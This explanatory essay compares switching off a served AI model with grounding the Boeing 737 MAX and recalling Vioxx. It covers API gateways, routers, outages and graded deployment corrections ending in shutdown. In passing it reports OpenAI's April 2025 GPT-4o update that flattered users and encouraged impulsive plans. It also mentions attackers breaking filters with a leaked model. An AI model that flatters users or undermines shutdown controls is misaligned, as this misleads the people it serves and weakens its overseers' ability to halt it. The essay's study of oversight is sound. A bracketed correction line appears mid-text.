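# Switching off a centrally served AI model, compared with grounding aircraft and recalling drugs

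## What a closed AI model is and what it means to halt one

A closed AI model is one whose developer keeps its weights private. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic's Claude models and most of OpenAI's GPT models are closed. Customers send requests over the internet to servers that hold the weights, and they receive only the model's answers. The developer can therefore withdraw the model by changing what the servers do. When an aircraft or a drug turns out to be dangerous, regulators have to deal with products that airlines, pharmacies and households already have. This suggests that a closed model is easier to halt than an aircraft fleet or a drug.

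### Weights and requests

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple, connected processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, explains that a weight is the strength of one such connection, and that training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. A large model has billions of weights. The main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training produces a set of files containing the weights. Halting a model is difficult mainly because these files are so expensive to produce and so cheap to copy.

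Customers reach a closed model through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to a model running on someone else's servers. OpenAI (2020) described its first API as "text in, text out", which is still a fair summary. For each request, the customer's software sends some text with a credential that identifies the account. The developer's systems check the account, often screen the text for harmful content, and pass it to a machine that has a copy of the weights loaded. The machine's chips run the text through the network and produce an answer piece by piece. Another filter may check the answer before it is sent back.

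A popular model runs as many copies at once, on several kinds of hardware, rather than on a single machine. Routing software decides which copy answers a customer, who seems to be talking to a single model. InfoQ (2025) described this arrangement in its report on a run of faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025, when Claude ran on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. A routing error affected 16% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, in the worst hour, and a separate misconfiguration corrupted answers on the servers with Google's chips. A copy's host is whoever operates the servers it runs on. The host is often the developer, but it need not be.

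### Why nobody can recall released weights

Closed models differ in how much access outsiders have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* starts its scale with models that no outsider can use, such as Google's Flamingo, followed by models available only through an app, and then models with an API. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own examples, without giving them the weights. A served model is any closed model that customers can use by sending requests to a server.

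An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone may download and run. The term is narrower than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers who call a release open keep back the training data or the full code. This matters a lot to a researcher who wants to rebuild the model but very little to someone who wants to stop it, because the weights are what others need to run and adapt it.

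Downloading a model creates a complete working copy that runs without checking in with a server or renewing a permission, and its holder can copy it again. Özcan and colleagues say such models have "no undo button". Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, but determined ones can still find a copy that somebody has stored or posted elsewhere. A developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, whereas the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to every user at once. Licence terms are an even weaker remedy. Meta's licence forbade military use, and Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

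Built-in safeguards do not solve this problem, since anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards through further training at little cost. Protective techniques have improved, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes the risks of a released model as spreading irreversibly. Honest users also benefit from holding the weights, because they can keep sensitive data on their own machines and need not worry that a supplier will cut them off.

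### The claim and where it came from

In its strongest form, the claim about served models is that one company can end public use everywhere with a single decision, without any customer's cooperation, because it controls all the servers the public uses. Every answer requires a fresh computation on a server, and customers hold only an account and the text of earlier answers, neither of which can run the model. An aircraft can still fly after its manufacturer has lost confidence in it, and a pill in a bathroom cabinet still works after the factory has closed. To stop the use of either, somebody has to reach the many parties that hold them and get them to act.

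The argument depends on a halt point, a place in the chain of supply where one decision stops all use that passes through it. It also depends on what "controls" means. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that the weights of a model served over an API never leave Anthropic's servers. This is right as far as ordinary customers are concerned but imprecise about who owns the servers, since by his own account Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power. For the argument to hold, the developer must be able to decide what the servers do. It may have that power over machines it rents, and may lack it over machines that run its model under someone else's management. The argument covers only public use, not the copies a developer runs for its own staff.

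The idea of deliberately keeping this kind of control goes back to the GPT-3 models, although the control was also partly a by-product of OpenAI's business model. In 2020 OpenAI gave three reasons for offering the models through an API instead of publishing them. The first was revenue, and the second was that few smaller companies could afford to run models of that size themselves. The third was that OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily through an API, whereas access to an open-source model "cannot be adjusted" if harmful applications appear.

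Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, developed a theory of the practice. AI researchers had been debating "publication norms", meaning which models, code and findings to publish and which to withhold. Shevlane thought this framing too narrow. A model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use, and a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information, much as a keycard lets a visitor into certain rooms of a building. Shevlane called this arrangement structured access. It needs controls on who may use the model and for what, and also controls on modification and reproduction, because a user who can alter or rebuild the model can remove the controls on use.

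Shevlane illustrated the problems with publishing a model using DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose answers were often offensive. The researchers published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online then had full use of the model, while the rest could not use it at all. Shevlane added that someone who gives out information cannot later take it back, and that recipients pass it on. A cloud service avoids both problems, since the developer can revoke an ability that turns out to be unsafe. He also considered ways of controlling copies on users' own hardware, such as licence keys that expire and encrypted weights that work only with a secret key. He judged that local control would be difficult and less secure than the cloud, and that it would not let the developer see what users were doing.

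The obvious objection was that this concentrates power in the developers' hands. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, so the company operating the switch need not decide when to use it. Shevlane also argued that open release does not spread power in the way people suppose, because it gives each user the freedom to use the technology as they like rather than a collective say in how everyone uses it. I think the second reply settles little about who should control the switch. The first describes arrangements that somebody would have to build, and until they exist the developer decides.

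[Correction: the garbled sentence above should read "The second reply settles little about who should hold the switch, and the first describes arrangements that somebody would have to build."]

A year later, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) asked in *Deployment corrections* what a developer should do once a dangerous model is already in use. They advised developers to keep control over access, take care where partners hold the weights, and prepare a graded set of measures ending in full shutdown. They limited the advice to models behind an interface, because restrictions on open models would be "largely unenforceable". Their precedents for emergency shutdown were nuclear reactors, financial circuit breakers and elevators. In each case an operator stops a system it already runs, so these precedents are closer to a data centre than to a fleet of aircraft.

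### Four things people call shutting down

A developer can refuse requests while leaving the servers on and the weights loaded. Customers then get an error message. The developer can refuse everybody or only certain accounts, and can restore service by reversing the change.

The company can also stop the servers, or load a different model onto them. Companies do this routinely to save money. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to the number of models, so Anthropic retires old models as it releases new ones. The files remain in storage, but restoring the model requires finding hardware and loading the weights again.

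Deleting the weights goes much further, and it would have to include every backup, which an outsider would find hard to verify. Anthropic has instead committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Even a retired model can remain available. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but continued to offer it to paying subscribers, and to API customers on request.

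No single developer can remove an ability from the world. If the worry is a model's skill at finding flaws in software, destroying that model removes the skill only if no other model has it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. Benchmarks are a rough guide to any particular dangerous skill, so the gap for that skill could be shorter or longer. A model's abilities can also outlast the original service through distillation, in which a developer trains another model on its answers so that the new model gains some of its abilities.

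Halting a model means stopping it from answering requests, either by refusing the requests or by stopping the servers. The comparable action in aviation is a grounding, an aviation authority's order that aircraft of a given type may not fly. Nobody calls a grounding a failure because other types are still flying. Nor is it fair to dismiss a halt because the model's weights still exist, as some critics do, since a grounding also leaves the aircraft intact.

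### Reach, speed, selectivity and permanence

"Easier to halt" is too vague to test as it stands. Four measures make it more exact.

- Reach is the share of copies that a halt stops. When Hugging Face removes an open-weight model, the reach is low, because every copy that people have already downloaded still runs.
- Speed is the time from the decision to the last answer. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within hours of a US government order, as Rozenshtein recounts.
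- Selectivity is how precisely a halt stops the intended uses and spares the rest. That order concerned foreign nationals only, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality and cut off everyone.
- Permanence is whether the halt holds. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after what Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts as 18 days of darkness.

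Scoring high on one measure can mean scoring lower on another. A developer that cannot tell its users apart can still act quickly and reach all of them by giving up selectivity. More permanence is not always better, because a mistaken halt does less damage if the developer can undo it.

For a served model, reaching every customer is different from reaching every copy, because a developer could cut off all its customers and leave a copy running for its own researchers. Speed has to be measured from a fixed starting point. O'Brien and colleagues mention two early withdrawals, of Microsoft's chatbot Tay after 16 hours and of Meta's science model Galactica after three days. Both times are measured from release, so they include the time the companies took to notice the trouble and decide to act, which a faster switch would not have shortened.

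## How an aircraft fleet is grounded and a drug recalled

Somebody has to decide on a halt, and then others have to carry it out. With aircraft, the second step is quick. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX about 85 hours after a fatal crash in March 2019, and US airlines landed their last passengers within about four hours of the order. A company can withdraw a drug just as abruptly, but by then patients have the tablets at home, and nobody can see whether they keep taking them.

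### What a grounding order does

An airliner needs several official permissions to fly. The manufacturer's home country approves the design, the country of registration certifies the individual aircraft, and the airline and its pilots hold their own certificates. A regulator can ground a type of aircraft without seizing anything by suspending a permission that every operator needs. AI developers hold no similar standing licence that a government could suspend.

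The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 with an emergency order, contained in *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). The order took effect immediately and applied to US airlines wherever they flew the MAX, and to anyone else flying it in US territory. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing but could not take off again. The FAA could still permit flights without passengers, for example to move an aircraft to storage or to test a repair. Airlines that disobeyed could lose their operating certificates, and pilots faced a fine of up to $1,466 per flight or the loss of their licences. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

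The European Union's regulator, EASA, used an airworthiness directive, a binding instruction about a safety problem in one type of aircraft. Its *Airworthiness Directive* (2019) suspended all Boeing 737 MAX flights but at first let operators move each aircraft once, in up to three flights, to a place where mechanics could work on it. Two weeks later EASA replaced that allowance with a permit system. The directive did not cover foreign airlines, so EASA issued a companion order, *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019), for those flying into, within or out of the EU. The Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (2019) suspended one airline's MAX 9s from midnight on 14 March and let any that had taken off before then fly back to base.

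### The Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The next day the FAA sent foreign regulators its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019), which gave the fleet size as 387 aircraft, 74 of them on the US register, and named all 59 operators.

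China acted first. Its regulator announced the suspension at 9:50 on the morning after the crash (Gandolfo, 2019, *China to Suspend All Boeing 737 Max 8 Flights After Fatal Crashes*) and gave airlines until six that evening to comply (Reuters, 2019, *China suspends commercial operations of Boeing 737-8 planes*). For the United States, the FAA (2021) kept a page of time-stamped statements, and *How U.S. Airlines Are Reacting to the Grounding of the Boeing 737* (Dobush, 2019) reported when the last passenger flight landed. The sequence below is in universal time.

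| Time (UTC) | Hours after the crash | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March, 05:44 | 0 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes |
| 11 March, 01:50 | 20 | China announces its grounding |
| 11 March, 10:00 | 28 | Deadline for Chinese airlines to stop |
| 12 March, 19:00 | 61 | The EU's suspension takes effect |
| 12 March, 22:10 | 64 | The FAA sees "no basis to order grounding" |
| 13 March, 19:00 | 85 | The FAA grounds the MAX |
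| 13 March, about 23:00 | 89 | The last US passenger flight lands at Newark |

A flight-tracking map showed about three dozen MAX aircraft in the air when the US announcement came, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). They flew on to their destinations, and the airlines spent the night moving the empty aircraft to storage. Of the 89 hours between the crash and the last landing, 85 were spent deciding, so a faster way of stopping aircraft could have saved at most the other four. Anthropic's withdrawal of its two models in June 2026 took a similar time to those four hours, coming within hours of a government order.

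Chinese airlines may even have stopped flying the MAX before they had to. No Chinese-operated MAX aircraft were in the air by 8 am, nearly two hours before the announcement, according to The Air Current's *China's aviation regulator orders grounding of 737 Max*. A tracking site apparently still listed a few Chinese flights after the announcement, so the stop may not have been quite complete. The disruption was modest for a fleet of 96 aircraft. The Oman Observer's *China orders airlines to suspend use of Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft* cited a data firm's count of at least 29 flights cancelled that day and 256 switched to a different aircraft.

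### Why the US decision took three and a half days

The FAA was waiting for data on the morning of 13 March, when Boeing staff called its head of safety, Ali Bahrami, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. They showed him the flight paths of the two crashed aircraft laid over each other, and the paths matched. Investigators had also found a part in the Ethiopian wreckage showing that the wing flaps were retracted, as they must be for MCAS, the flight-control software under suspicion, to operate. Bahrami told the committee's staff that he went straight to the acting administrator's office and said, "we need to ground the fleet". The FAA issued the grounding order that afternoon.

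The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that individual engineers in the FAA's Seattle office had recommended grounding the aircraft sooner, while the investigation continued, because the two accidents looked alike to them. One of them made a preliminary estimate that the risk of another crash was more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow, the NZ Herald reported. An FAA official said the analysis suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days. The engineer never completed the analysis, and managers never reviewed it, because detailed flight data were lacking. But the inspector general also concluded that the FAA had acted in line with its usual process for assessing risk after an accident, according to HSToday's summary.

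These findings are compatible. Both agencies had the legal power to stop flights immediately, but the FAA's process required evidence of a common cause before a grounding, whereas EASA grounded the aircraft because it could not rule one out. The FAA's insistence on evidence was defensible after the first crash but less so after the second.

The delay is also much longer if counted from the first crash, 135 days before the US order. In November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should handle the fault, and by March it expected to require changes to the flight-control software no later than April. It had chosen to repair the aircraft rather than ground them, and the second crash came before the repair was ready. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in a served model faces the same choice, even though it can switch the model off.

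### One fleet, many regulators

The FAA's order covered 74 of the 387 aircraft, plus any foreign MAX that entered US territory. Although the United States had approved the design, each country had to decide whether to ground the aircraft for its own airlines and airspace. The House Transportation Committee noted that by 12 March regulators in ten countries, including China, Australia, Britain and Germany, had grounded the aircraft, and airlines in several others had stopped flying it on their own initiative. A week after the US order, the FAA (2019) wrote to foreign regulators again to say that the order remained in force, but it could not require them to ground the aircraft.

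The worldwide grounding therefore happened in stages. The South China Morning Post's *How every Boeing 737 MAX was grounded in five days* estimated that 115 aircraft stopped flying on the first day, 84 on the second and 88 on the third. The claim about served models is stronger here, because a developer can switch off a model without waiting for dozens of governments to agree. On the MAX's timetable, that would have saved days worldwide, but only a few hours within the United States.

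Compliance was unusually easy to check because airliners broadcast their identity and position, and public websites plot them on a map. While governments were still deciding whether to ground the 737 MAX, Quartz's *There are at least 80 737 Max 8s in the sky* explained how to find the ones in flight by entering the type's code on a tracking site. In April 2021, Boeing recommended that airlines park some MAX aircraft because of a possible electrical defect. Travel Radar reported that the data company Cirium had analysed the same kind of data and found that none of the nearly 90 affected aircraft had flown since 9 April, so outsiders could confirm that the airlines had followed the recommendation.

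### How the order was lifted

The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Boeing had to redesign the flight-control software, and the FAA had to test it. FAA pilots flew the modified aircraft for three days in the summer of 2020. In August the agency published its proposed changes for 45 days of public comment. Regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the EU then spent nine days evaluating pilot training. Meanwhile, investigators and engineers found other problems that seemed unrelated to the two crashes and that might have gone undiscovered in a shorter grounding.

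The FAA rescinded its order on 18 November 2020, but parked aircraft could not return to service immediately. Under the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), owners of existing US aircraft first had to make the required changes. Airlines also had to train their pilots and maintain aircraft that had stood idle for more than a year. The FAA itself inspected and certified each new MAX that Boeing had built during the grounding. Commercial flights resumed in early December. Other countries again decided for themselves, and China did not bring the aircraft back until January 2023.

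Nobody could return the grounded aircraft to service by reversing one setting. Each aircraft had to meet the conditions for return, and its airline had to show that it did. By contrast, a developer can restore a served model for all its customers at once, even if the problem remains.

### Have decisions become faster?

Two later cases suggest that the speed of a decision depends heavily on the accident. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737-9 over Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely, so investigators had the aircraft to examine, and the damage was obvious. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day, according to its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*. The agency's head later said it had acted "within hours of the incident". Airlines could return each aircraft to service once it had passed an inspection.

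On 4 November 2025 the left engine and the pylon that holds it to the wing came off a UPS MD-11 freighter as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky, and the aircraft crashed. Four days later the FAA sent an emergency directive to all known US owners and operators, prohibiting further flight until they had inspected and corrected each aircraft by an approved method. This was slightly slower than in 2019, but the agency acted after one crash and before anyone had established the cause, whereas it had waited for a second crash before grounding the MAX.

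The order to ground the MD-11 mattered less because the aircraft had few operators. According to ch-aviation, FedEx had 58 and UPS had 26, with only one other operator. *Some UPS and FedEx planes are grounded* (Duster, 2025) reported that both companies had grounded their MD-11 fleets before the FAA acted. When two firms operate nearly all the aircraft of a type, they can stop most flights without a regulator. FedEx and UPS also had a strong interest in doing so and could use other aircraft for their cargo.

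A week after the crash order, the FAA replaced it with a broader directive, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025). AVweb's *FAA Expands MD-11 Grounding to DC-10 and MD-10* explained that the new directive also covered older relatives of the MD-11 with a similar engine mounting. Design records allowed the FAA to define the group at risk by a shared part. The first directive had not specified what repairs would be enough, and the argument about the aircraft's future went on for months. In April 2026, Louisville's congressman urged the FAA to ground the MD-11 permanently (McGarvey, 2026).

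Three cases are too few to establish a trend, but in these a regulator decided in under a day when the defect was obvious and took several days when it was not. The legal process was much the same in all three.

### Recalling a drug

Drugs also need official approval, but regulators rarely stop sales by withdrawing it. In the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can withdraw approval, normally after offering the manufacturer a hearing, which takes too long in an emergency. In 2004 the agency also could not order the recall of an ordinary prescription drug. It could ask the company to act, warn the public, and go to court to seize stock. In practice the manufacturer carries out the recall.

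The company and the FDA first decide whether the recall should stop at wholesalers, extend to pharmacies or go all the way to patients. The manufacturer then writes to the businesses it supplied, which stop selling the product, set their stock aside for return and pass the notice on to their own customers. To check whether the notice got through, the company may then contact all of the recipients, a sample as small as 2%, or none, depending on the danger. Such a small sample would be an unusual way to check an aircraft grounding, but a drug has far too many holders for anyone to inspect them all.

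Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold mainly for arthritis, is the best-known drug withdrawal. The FDA approved it in 1999. A large trial in 2000 found several times as many heart attacks in patients taking Vioxx as in those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen might have protected the heart, and the trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. The FDA added a warning to the label in 2002. In September 2004, a trial comparing Vioxx with a placebo found about twice the risk of heart attacks and strokes, with the difference appearing after 18 months of use. Merck announced a worldwide withdrawal on 30 September, about a week after it learned of the result.

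Merck decided to withdraw the drug more than four years after the first strong warning, and a week after the result that ended the dispute. The announcement reached further than any MAX order because Merck was the only supplier, so its decision ended new sales in more than 80 countries. In that respect a patented drug resembles a served model more closely than an airliner does, since the manufacturer can stop all further sales.

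Merck also had to deal with the tablets it had already sold. It estimated that about 2 million people were taking Vioxx, and it told them to stop and offered refunds for any tablets they returned. In its accounts, it estimated the value of returned product at about $490 million, roughly ten weeks of sales at the previous year's rate, so a lot of stock was evidently still between the factory and the patient. This dollar estimate does not show what share of the tablets came back, or how much of the returned stock came from pharmacies and how much from homes.

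How long patients went on taking Vioxx is even less certain. Pharmacies could stop dispensing it within days, but a patient who had just collected a 90-day supply and missed the news could have continued for three months, and one who kept a few tablets for bad days could have continued longer. Heavy news coverage probably made such cases uncommon, but no authority tracks a tablet once a pharmacy has dispensed it. Vioxx is the best physical example for the claim about served models because each patient had to choose to give up a product that still worked.

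### Advantages of a physical fleet

Aircraft support the claim much less, although airlines all over the world hold them. Each has a serial number and an owner on a national register, which is how the FAA could count the whole MAX fleet the day after the crash. Flying one takes a runway, a trained crew and air traffic controllers, and the crew or the controllers can refuse. Anyone with a tracking app could see an airline ignoring a grounding, and the airline would risk its whole business for a few flights. For these reasons, the MAX grounding was almost complete, the exception being empty flights that regulators allowed.

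Boeing's customers also could not copy a grounded MAX. Boeing needed workers, parts and months to build more, and a new aircraft could not enter service without a certificate. Regulators therefore knew how many MAX aircraft existed, and that number changed slowly, so a grounding that covered every MAX in March 2019 still covered every one a year later.

Model weights don't naturally have any of these properties. A copy is a set of files that no public register lists, and from outside a data centre the chips running it are hard to tell from chips running anything else. Customers can confirm within minutes that a public service has stopped, but they cannot see whether another copy is still running elsewhere. To produce anything like the FAA's list of 387 aircraft and 59 operators, a government would have to ask the developer where the copies are and rely on the answer.

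## How a developer switches off a model it serves

A developer can stop a served model at several points between the customer and the weights. It can refuse requests close to the customer with little more than a change of settings. Shutting down the machines that hold the weights takes longer and may not stop the service, because engineers built it to keep running when it loses machines. Companies rarely switch off a popular model in a hurry, so most of the public evidence comes from ordinary faults at OpenAI and Anthropic, which often publish accounts of what broke and when.

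### The path of a request

A request from a customer's program first reaches a gateway, the servers that accept traffic from the internet and screen out attacks. Engineers can add a rule there that rejects all requests, or only those from one country or network address. The rule takes effect once the gateway's servers receive it, but it does not stop requests that have already passed through. A service may also have several entrances, such as a web page and an API. In September 2025, faulty traffic-protection rules blocked some of the code that draws the ChatGPT web page, and OpenAI estimated that up to 20% of page loads failed to show an answer. The fault was in the web page, not the model, and software using the API did not need the blocked code.

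The developer's systems then check the account. If they check it on every request, blocking an account stops it at its next request. Blocking sign-ins is much weaker. Programs that use the API send a key with each request instead of signing in, so the developer has to cancel the keys as well. For almost three hours on 11 March 2026, a database fault prevented customers from signing in to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, or renewing an earlier sign-in. API traffic continued normally, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai (including login issues for Claude Code)* (2026).

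The account check also tests whether a customer has exceeded their usage limit. On 2 June 2026 the system behind this check failed for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and customers who were within their limit got the error message for exceeding it. OpenAI (2026) reported that another of its services only slowed down during the same fault. A developer could deliberately stop a product in much the same way by setting every customer's limit to zero.

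The router is the next place a developer can act, and the obvious one for halting a single model, because removing that model from the router's list leaves the others available. A routing change can take effect very quickly. OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025) reports that on 24 June 2025 one wrong rule sent requests for its chat-completions API to the wrong destination, and most of them failed for 13 minutes. Those 13 minutes include the time engineers took to find and remove the rule.

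A request's path ends at the machines that run the model. Engineers can unload the weights, stop the servers or disconnect the power, which also ends any answer in progress. But they have to do this on every machine that runs the model, and losing some machines may have little effect. On the night of 9 June 2025, a routine update cut a large number of OpenAI's servers off from the network. Two hours later, only about 5% of requests were failing. OpenAI reported that failures eventually peaked at about 35% for ChatGPT and 25% for the API.

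Engineers also move work away from disrupted servers. OpenAI began shifting traffic elsewhere about an hour after an infrastructure provider's maintenance disrupted one region on 23 July 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic had ended a fault in March by moving the affected work to healthy machines, according to *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026). To halt a model by shutting down its servers, a developer would have to stop its own staff and software from moving the work to other servers. It may also need the cooperation of other companies that run some of the servers.

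### Measures short of a shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues sort a developer's options into five groups.

| Measure | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocks some people, or admits only a chosen group | Cutting off accounts with a record of misuse |
| Limits on frequency | Caps requests, users or applications | Allowing fewer prompts an hour, so that automated programs cannot run continuously |
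| Limits on features | Filters answers or withdraws functions | Blocking answers that contain malware or the genome of a virus |
| Limits on uses | Forbids certain applications or disconnects tools | Preventing the model from browsing the web |
| Shutdown | Withdraws the model, cuts its power or destroys it | Withdrawing a model until independent reviewers approve its return |

The developer can enforce most of these measures with software, but a ban on certain uses is harder to enforce because a request seldom reveals what the customer will do with the answer. O'Brien and colleagues say that banning high-stakes applications requires checking who the customers are. A developer can also combine measures. In one of their examples, someone uses a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer keeps the model available to customers whose own safety depends on it, and moves everyone else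 to the previous generation until it fixes the problem.

However, exempting some customers from a halt can fail if their accounts are not secure. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company whose filters are failing against attacks that people devised with a leaked rival model. The company considers exempting its most trusted customers, but the attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws its own model from everyone.

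The milder measures may matter more in practice than the final one. Microsoft withdrew Tay and Meta withdrew Galactica before other businesses depended on them. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that customers have built into their products. They propose the graded measures partly so that a developer can act early as a precaution.

### How long a halt takes

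The time from the start of a problem to the model's last answer has four parts:

total time = detection + decision + execution + spread to all servers

The speed of a halt covers only execution and spread, and detection and decision can easily take longer.

Developers quickly detect a fault that breaks the service itself. On 11 December 2024, new monitoring software overloaded the systems that manage OpenAI's servers and disrupted all of its services. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) reports that alerts reached engineers three minutes before customers were affected. A model that gives bad answers promptly and without technical errors is harder to catch. When three faults degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025, InfoQ reported that the complaints at first looked like normal variation. More sensitive alarms would help, but staff stop taking alarms seriously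 when too many are false.

The decision depends on who has the authority to act and how much harm a mistake would do. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to settle this beforehand, including who decides when senior managers are unavailable. They suggest automatic action where a person would be too slow. For example, a filter should block the design of a pathogen without waiting for approval, since nobody can take the text back once a customer has it. They also point to Toyota's Andon cord, which any production worker can pull to stop the line. Giving many employees that power would speed up the decision but probably cause more mistaken halts, which are disruptive when hundreds of millions of people use the model.

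To switch off a model, engineers need access to their own controls. In the December 2024 outage, OpenAI's engineers identified the cause within minutes but could not remove the monitoring software, because doing so required the management systems it had overloaded. The first group of servers recovered 80 minutes after the engineers found the cause, and the last took more than four hours. OpenAI promised to build emergency access for such cases. Six months later, in the June 2025 fault, it lacked an emergency tool for reconnecting servers to the network, which again prolonged the recovery. In both cases the engineers were trying to restore a service, but without access to these controls they also could not have changed settings to halt a model.

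How long a change takes to reach every server depends on the number of servers and how cautiously the company introduces changes. OpenAI had hundreds of server clusters (groups of servers managed as a unit), and the faulty change of December 2024 reached all of them in 29 minutes. Many services kept working at first because each machine had stored the others' internal addresses, which expired over the next 20 minutes. A halt that relied on withdrawing an address or a permission would be delayed in the same way wherever machines kept an old copy.

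After several of these faults, OpenAI said it would introduce changes in stages and check each stage before going further. Staging changes is sensible for routine updates, but it would slow an emergency halt unless the developer kept a faster route. Staff would have to rehearse that route, and a mistake in a rehearsal could cause an outage.

Automated systems can also undo engineers' changes. On 25 July 2026, OpenAI's engineers removed a faulty configuration that was preventing users from reaching ChatGPT and other services. About an hour and a half later, an automated system restored it because a bug had kept the engineers' block on it from working properly (OpenAI, 2026). The same kind of bug could switch a halted model back on, so engineers need to keep checking after the model stops answering.

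### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too eager to please. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives dates that show roughly how long each stage took.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early use for two days and by Sunday could see that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer adds to each conversation, which reduced the problem without replacing the model. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that all free users had the old version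 again and that paying users would follow (Neowin, *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, 2025).

The episode lasted about five days. Detecting the problem and deciding what to do took longer than replacing the model, much as with the 737 MAX. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its other tests looked good and a small group of trial users had liked the update. It had no test for sycophancy that could have blocked the release.

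The 24 hours are weak evidence of how fast OpenAI could have refused requests. OpenAI replaced the new version gradually so that ChatGPT's roughly 500 million users would have a stable, working service throughout. A developer facing real danger could accept an interruption. The system prompt change OpenAI made the night before is better evidence of how quickly it could act on a model in use.

### Answers that are already running

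Refusing requests at the gateway stops new ones, but the machines keep working on those they have already accepted. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose the longest permitted answer is 128,000 tokens and the model produces 80 tokens a second. That answer would take 128,000 ÷ 80 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

If the developer refuses new requests from noon and lets those already running finish, the last answer could arrive at 12:27. If the refusal takes another five minutes to reach every server, the last answer could arrive at 12:32. Most answers would finish sooner, since a typical short answer of 400 tokens takes five seconds. Even if every answer ran to the maximum length and requests came in at a steady rate, half of those running at noon would finish by about 12:13.

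A developer can promise to stop a model within minutes only if the model's answers are short or the developer is willing to cut open connections. For routine maintenance, engineers usually prefer to let running answers finish, since customers dislike having answers cut off. In an emergency they can close the connections, but customers keep whatever text has already arrived. Engineers should also cancel the computation, or a machine may keep producing an answer that nobody receives.

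### Batch jobs, agents and fallback

Developers also sell batch processing, in which a customer submits a large file of requests and collects the answers hours later at a lower price. Queued requests have already passed the gateway and the account check, so refusing new traffic doesn't stop them. Engineers have to stop the queue or remove the model at the router. If they only pause the queue, the work will resume when the model returns. Customers can still download finished answers, which are stored as ordinary text, unless the developer blocks that too.

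A developer can usually stop even a long-running agent by switching off the model it uses. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching files and running commands. It normally sends a new request for each step, so an agent that has worked for two days stops when its next request fails. But a program that the agent started on the customer's computer keeps running, and a database that it was halfway through reorganising stays in that state. Switching off the model does not undo anything the agent has done, so somebody may have to clean up after an abrupt stop.

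O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to agree on a fallback with customers in safety-critical work before anything goes wrong. The customer might switch to an older model, conventional software or human staff. The contract would include the fallback and the developer's right to restrict the model.

Some customers' programs already switch to a second model when the first returns an error, and a developer can set up its own router to do the same, so the customer may hardly notice the halt. Switching works well if only one version has the fault, as with GPT-4o. If the danger is a skill that both models have, an agent could resume the same work on the second model seconds later. O'Brien and colleagues say that a developer may need to withdraw earlier versions too when it is unclear whether going back would solve the problem. The developer cannot withdraw a rival's model.

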